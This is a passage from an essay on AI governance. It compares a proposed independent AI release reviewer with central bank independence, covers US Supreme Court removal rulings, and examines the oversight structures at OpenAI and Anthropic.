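McCallum also thought that economists were too pessimistic about central banks without binding constraints. As he repeated in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, a bank needn't give in to temptation just because it could. It can see that people will come to expect any inflation it regularly creates, and stop trying to surprise them. Applied to an AI reviewer, this is the same as the earlier argument from reputation, and it has the same weakness if one model is worth far more than the rest.

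### How much friction is enough

The usual reply to McCallum, which Rogoff also gave, is that taking power back is slow, public and politically damaging. The reviewer's independence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose developers think the government might replace a reviewer whose weight is 5 with one whose weight is 1 before their model comes up for a decision. They will still do the safety work as long as the chance of replacement is below two-thirds, by the same arithmetic as for a developer who is unsure how strict the reviewer is.

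Delay helps even if reversing the decision does the government no political harm. Suppose the unsafe model loses 10 percent of its value every month as newer models overtake it. After six months its benefit is 53, so the government would gain only 3 by forcing its release. After seven months the benefit is 48, which is less than the expected harm of 50. If the reversal also does the government 20 in political harm, through embarrassment and lost votes, a delay of four months is enough to remove any gain from forcing the release.

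A reversal can take months or years if a legislature has to repeal a statute, but only a day if a president can dismiss an official. Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, but in March 2021 President Erdoğan dismissed its governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised interest rates by two percentage points. Ağbal had held the job for less than five months and was the third governor Erdoğan had dismissed in under two years. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened, and inflation passed 80 percent the following year.

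The lira's fall didn't save Ağbal, but many governments fear that kind of reaction. Currency and bond traders lose money when a central bank gives in, so they respond within hours and the government's borrowing becomes more expensive. An AI reviewer wouldn't have this protection. If a government replaced a strict reviewer with a lenient one, the most visible result might be a rise in the developers' share prices.

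### The evidence from central banks

Most of the evidence that legal independence makes a difference comes from comparing countries. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) rated the central banks of 16 rich countries on a scale from 1 to 4 and compared the ratings with economic results between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the highest rating and average inflation of about 3 percent a year. New Zealand and Spain had the lowest ratings and inflation of about 8 percent. The more independent banks seemed to have achieved low inflation without reducing growth or raising unemployment, neither of which was clearly related to the ratings.

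*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers 72 countries over four decades. It scores 16 features of each central bank's legal position, such as the governor's term of office and the limits on lending to the government. In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries the law made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Argentina changed its governor almost once a year on average. Governors may also lose their jobs because inflation is high, so turnover isn't necessarily the cause. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge a body's independence by its statute.

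Countries with independent central banks may also differ in other ways. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that the financial sector explains both the independence and the low inflation. Where banks dislike inflation and have political influence, they obtain an independent central bank and then defend it. Once Posen controlled for the strength of this opposition, independence no longer predicted a country's inflation rate. The argument also applies to the public as a whole. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices even if their central bank had not been legally independent.

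Later tests gave mixed results. Campillo and Miron (1997) compared 62 countries and found that independence mattered little once they controlled for factors such as openness to trade. Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found signs that researchers were more likely to publish results favourable to independence, but some effect on inflation remained after they corrected for this.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) may explain part of the disagreement. It found that giving central banks independence reduced inflation mainly in countries where politicians faced moderate constraints. Politicians under weak constraints could ignore the new law, while countries with strong constraints had less to correct. Where reform did reduce inflation, government spending tended to rise, perhaps because the political pressure shifted to spending. A government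 that couldn't influence its AI reviewer might similarly favour a developer in other ways, for example by exempting military models or weakening liability.

Governments made their central banks independent before these results were available. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) describes the spread of independence as an extraordinarily rapid global revolution that had practically ended by the Bank of England Act of 1998. The evidence gives some support for independence, but none of it comes from an institution that had to stop a product.

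### What Congress can still give an AI regulator

A standard way for Congress to protect an agency's independence was to put it under several commissioners whom the president could remove only for a cause such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended this protection for most regulators in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six of the nine justices held that Congress can't prevent a president from doing this, and they overruled a precedent from 1935.

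The commission makes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The majority based its decision on these functions, regarding all three as parts of the executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. An agency that licensed frontier models would almost certainly exercise that power. The agency in Anthropic's framework would too, even though it would have to ask a court for a ban, because bringing the lawsuit is itself an executive act.

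Accountability was central to the majority's reasoning. If officials who answer to the president misuse their power, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". The majority also doubted that agencies shielded from the president were ever truly independent, since they tend to depend more on Congress. The accountability argument has force against a cautious AI institution, which would often have to refuse things that voters want. But presidential control doesn't guarantee that anybody takes the blame, as the release of GPT-5.6 showed.

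On the same day, five justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining. The Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal, largely because the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, had also been outside presidential control. The majority opinion also describes a textbook case of commitment. Congress had printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency was almost worthless, and it realised that it would have to "tie its own hands".

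Even the Federal Reserve's protection has uncertain limits. The Supreme Court required notice and a chance to respond before a dismissal but didn't fully define what counts as cause. President Trump could therefore try again, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out.

An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for precedents from the founding era, and frontier AI regulation has none. Congress probably couldn't put the regulator inside the Federal Reserve either, because a footnote in *Cook* says the ruling doesn't endorse giving the bank powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

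| Protection | Could Congress give it to a new AI regulator? |
|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Almost certainly not, if the body makes rules, decides cases or sues |
| Removal only for cause, for a body that only investigates and reports | Possibly |
| Fixed terms of office | Yes, but the president could end them early |
| Senate confirmation, a quorum and supermajority votes | Yes |
| Money from outside the annual budget | Probably, since the Supreme Court upheld such funding for a consumer finance agency in 2024 |
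| A home inside the Federal Reserve | Probably not |

Voting rules may help a commission keep its independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Congress can require a quorum, or more than a bare majority, before an agency acts. If a developer needs the approval of four out of five commissioners to release a model, the commission will be more cautious than its typical member. Dismissals also become partly self-defeating, because a president who removed three sceptics would leave two commissioners who couldn't approve a release until the Senate confirmed replacements, unless the law allowed temporary ones.

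The same voting rule has the opposite effect if developers may release their models unless the commission objects, because three dismissals would then leave nobody able to stop a release. How well the commission withstands political pressure therefore depends on whether its silence legally counts as refusal, as it does under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval, or as permission. If silence counts as refusal, a missing quorum also delays safe models, just as a staff shortage would.

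Congress could also separate inspection from the power to refuse a release. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and it distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from enforcement. An inspectorate that examined models and reported to Congress might keep its protection from removal, while an agency under the president decided what to do with its reports. The inspectors couldn't stop a release, but if the president overruled the agency's refusal, the public would know what they had found, which would make overruling it politically harder.

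These limits apply to American institutions. A treaty protects the European Central Bank's independence, and changing that treaty is far harder than passing a law because all the member states would have to agree. The EU's AI Office has no comparable protection of its own because it is part of the European Commission.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A company can bind itself without waiting for Congress, and OpenAI tried to do so early on. A nonprofit board with a duty to humanity rather than to investors controlled the business. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with them.

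Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI board's right to fire Sam Altman. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to lose money because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

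No release was at stake in this case, although people often remember it as safety losing to money. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026).

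The episode is better evidence of the limits of formal power. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and its main supplier of computing power. A board that had blocked a valuable model might have met the same resistance. It might also have had more support, since it could have pointed to a specific danger, while the directors in 2023 gave the staff only a vague explanation.

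OpenAI has since given the decision about releases to a smaller body, the Safety and Security Committee, which it formed in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the company's safety leaders, left that same month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by TIME. Altman was at first a member of the committee. That September, OpenAI turned it into a committee of outside directors led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

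The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure. Under the terms they negotiated, the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can require extra safeguards and halt a release, even if the model has passed the company's own tests. On safety questions, the directors must consider the company's mission, not shareholders' interests.

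The committee can therefore stop a release, and more directly than most bodies described so far. It is unknown whether it has ever done so. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, saying the committee's proceedings were confidential. The committee therefore can't show that its power to stop a release has been used or tested, as Rosenbacke and colleagues ask.

Its independence from the company is also incomplete. When the new structure took effect, all of the foundation's directors except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The two attorneys general can enforce the terms, which gives the committee an outside defender that the 2023 directors lacked.

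### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's version works through appointments to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, their task is to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

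The documents that Anthropic filed that month for its stock-market listing describe two shares with special voting rights. The Trust holds one, Class T, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats. A company owned by the seven founders holds the other, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how that share is voted, and the public's Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9 percent. The founders can therefore outvote outside investors but can't choose a majority of the board.

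Under this structure, the trustees cannot block a model themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. But according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the filing gives it no direct power even to dismiss the chief executive, and it exercises its authority by choosing directors. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade those directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to win a vote.

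In early October 2026, a chief executive of Anthropic who wanted to release a model could have won a board vote even if every director appointed by the Trust opposed it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats, four of them filled by the Trust, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

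There is no public case of the Trust stopping a release. Anthropic presented both its decision to hold back Mythos Preview and its later delay of a training run as the company's own. The Trust may have influenced either decision, since it also advises the board and the company's leaders. It presumably also had a say in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because the board was supposed to consult it about changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Any objections the trustees may have raised did not prevent that change.

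Under the terms that the Trust's designers described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), stockholders could also amend it together with the trustees, and a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without them. The designers called the second route a failsafe against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that this could leave the Trust with little real power, and notes that the company and some of its large stockholders had a right to enforce the arrangement, but the public did not.

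How much of this still applies is unclear. loops found that by October 2026 the company's charter barred anyone from converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one without the trustees' consent. Any way around the trustees must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. The founders' share also matters if it counts in a vote on an amendment. If an amendment needed two-thirds of all votes, for example, the founders could block it alone, or pass it with a third of the other votes. This would protect the Trust from impatient investors but leave it dependent on the seven founders, whose company it is supposed to check.

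Gioino reports a warning from Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who compare both companies with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides fought for years. In December 2025 the brand's new owner, Magnum, introduced term limits that forced out the board's long-serving chair, so even an owner that can't abolish an independent board may be able to change who is eligible to serve on it.

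### What makes independence last

Long terms help most when they are staggered. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president who waits for terms to expire normally replaces only two in four years. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms but elect their own successors, which protects the group better than it protects a member who disagrees with the others.

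A separate budget does little to protect an agency's independence if its leaders lack secure tenure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, President Trump's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being and ordered the staff to stop most of their work. After *Slaughter*, a president could do the same to an AI regulator with its own source of funds.

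The institution also needs its own experts, or it will depend on the people it is supposed to restrain. The Federal Reserve employs several hundred economists, so it doesn't have to rely on commercial banks to tell it what inflation is. OpenAI's directors had to rely on Altman for much of what they knew about the company. An AI reviewer with secure tenure but no engineers could refuse a release but couldn't explain why, which would make it easy to attack.

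A narrow mandate gives an institution fewer enemies and lets outsiders see more easily whether it has exceeded its powers. Debelle and Fischer recommended in 1994 that a government set the central bank's goal and let the bank choose how to reach it. For AI, the legislature could set the highest acceptable risk and let the institution judge whether a model exceeds it. This would also answer part of the objection that no expert can settle how much risk society should accept. But a mandate written for one danger, such as biological weapons, may not cover the next.

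Outside support is probably the hardest condition to meet. The Second Bank of the United States had a federal charter and independent directors, but President Andrew Jackson attacked it as a tool of the rich. In 1832 he vetoed the renewal of its charter and then easily won re-election. The charter had an expiry date, so he didn't need to repeal it. If Posen is right, modern central banks last longer because banks and savers want what they provide.

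Most of the people who benefit from a cautious AI institution would never learn that it had prevented a disaster, while the developers and customers it disappointed would know what they had lost. Developers' employees could oppose or support the institution. OpenAI's employees forced a reversal in 2023, when their shares were at stake, but many employees of frontier companies joined the July 2026 appeal for a way to pace AI research. Other allies might include hospitals and banks that suffer from AI-assisted hacking, insurers, and developers that have paid for safety work and don't want a careless competitor to undercut them.

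### A body that answers to nobody

An institution can also become too independent. Debelle and Fischer concluded that research hadn't shown that more independence is always better. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had the best reputation for fighting inflation, yet Germany went through two large recessions after 1980 to keep inflation low. If the public had believed in the bank's determination, keeping inflation low should have done less economic damage. In *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence*, Jörg Bibow criticizes the theory of time inconsistency for covering only politicians' temptations and leaving out the danger of giving central bankers too much freedom.

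The danger is greater with AI because excessive caution is so hard to detect. If the members of an overcautious institution chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, they could keep appointing people who shared their error. A careless institution that chose its members this way would be just as hard to correct.

In *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, Christina and David Romer suggest putting a board of trustees between elected officials and the central bank's policymakers. Elected officials would choose the trustees, who would choose the policymakers. Elected officials would keep some long-run influence but couldn't punish anyone for a particular decision. Anthropic's structure is similar, except that no elected official chooses its trustees. In the United States, *Slaughter* seems to rule this design out for a public agency with the power to block releases.

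A president who controls such an agency can also become hard to check. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that if Congress tried to take back powers it had given to agencies, the president would probably veto the law. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. If Congress gives an AI agency broad powers and later dislikes how the president uses them, it may be unable to take them back.

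One compromise is to let elected politicians change the institution's mandate or its members, but only after a delay. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next election. In the example of the unsafe model, a seven-month delay removes any reason to change the reviewer for the sake of that model, while voters can still correct a reviewer who is consistently too strict or too lenient. The delay has to be short relative to the pace of AI development. If the critical period lasts only 18 months, as in Gan's full-speed scenario, a two-year delay would leave the institution unaccountable throughout.
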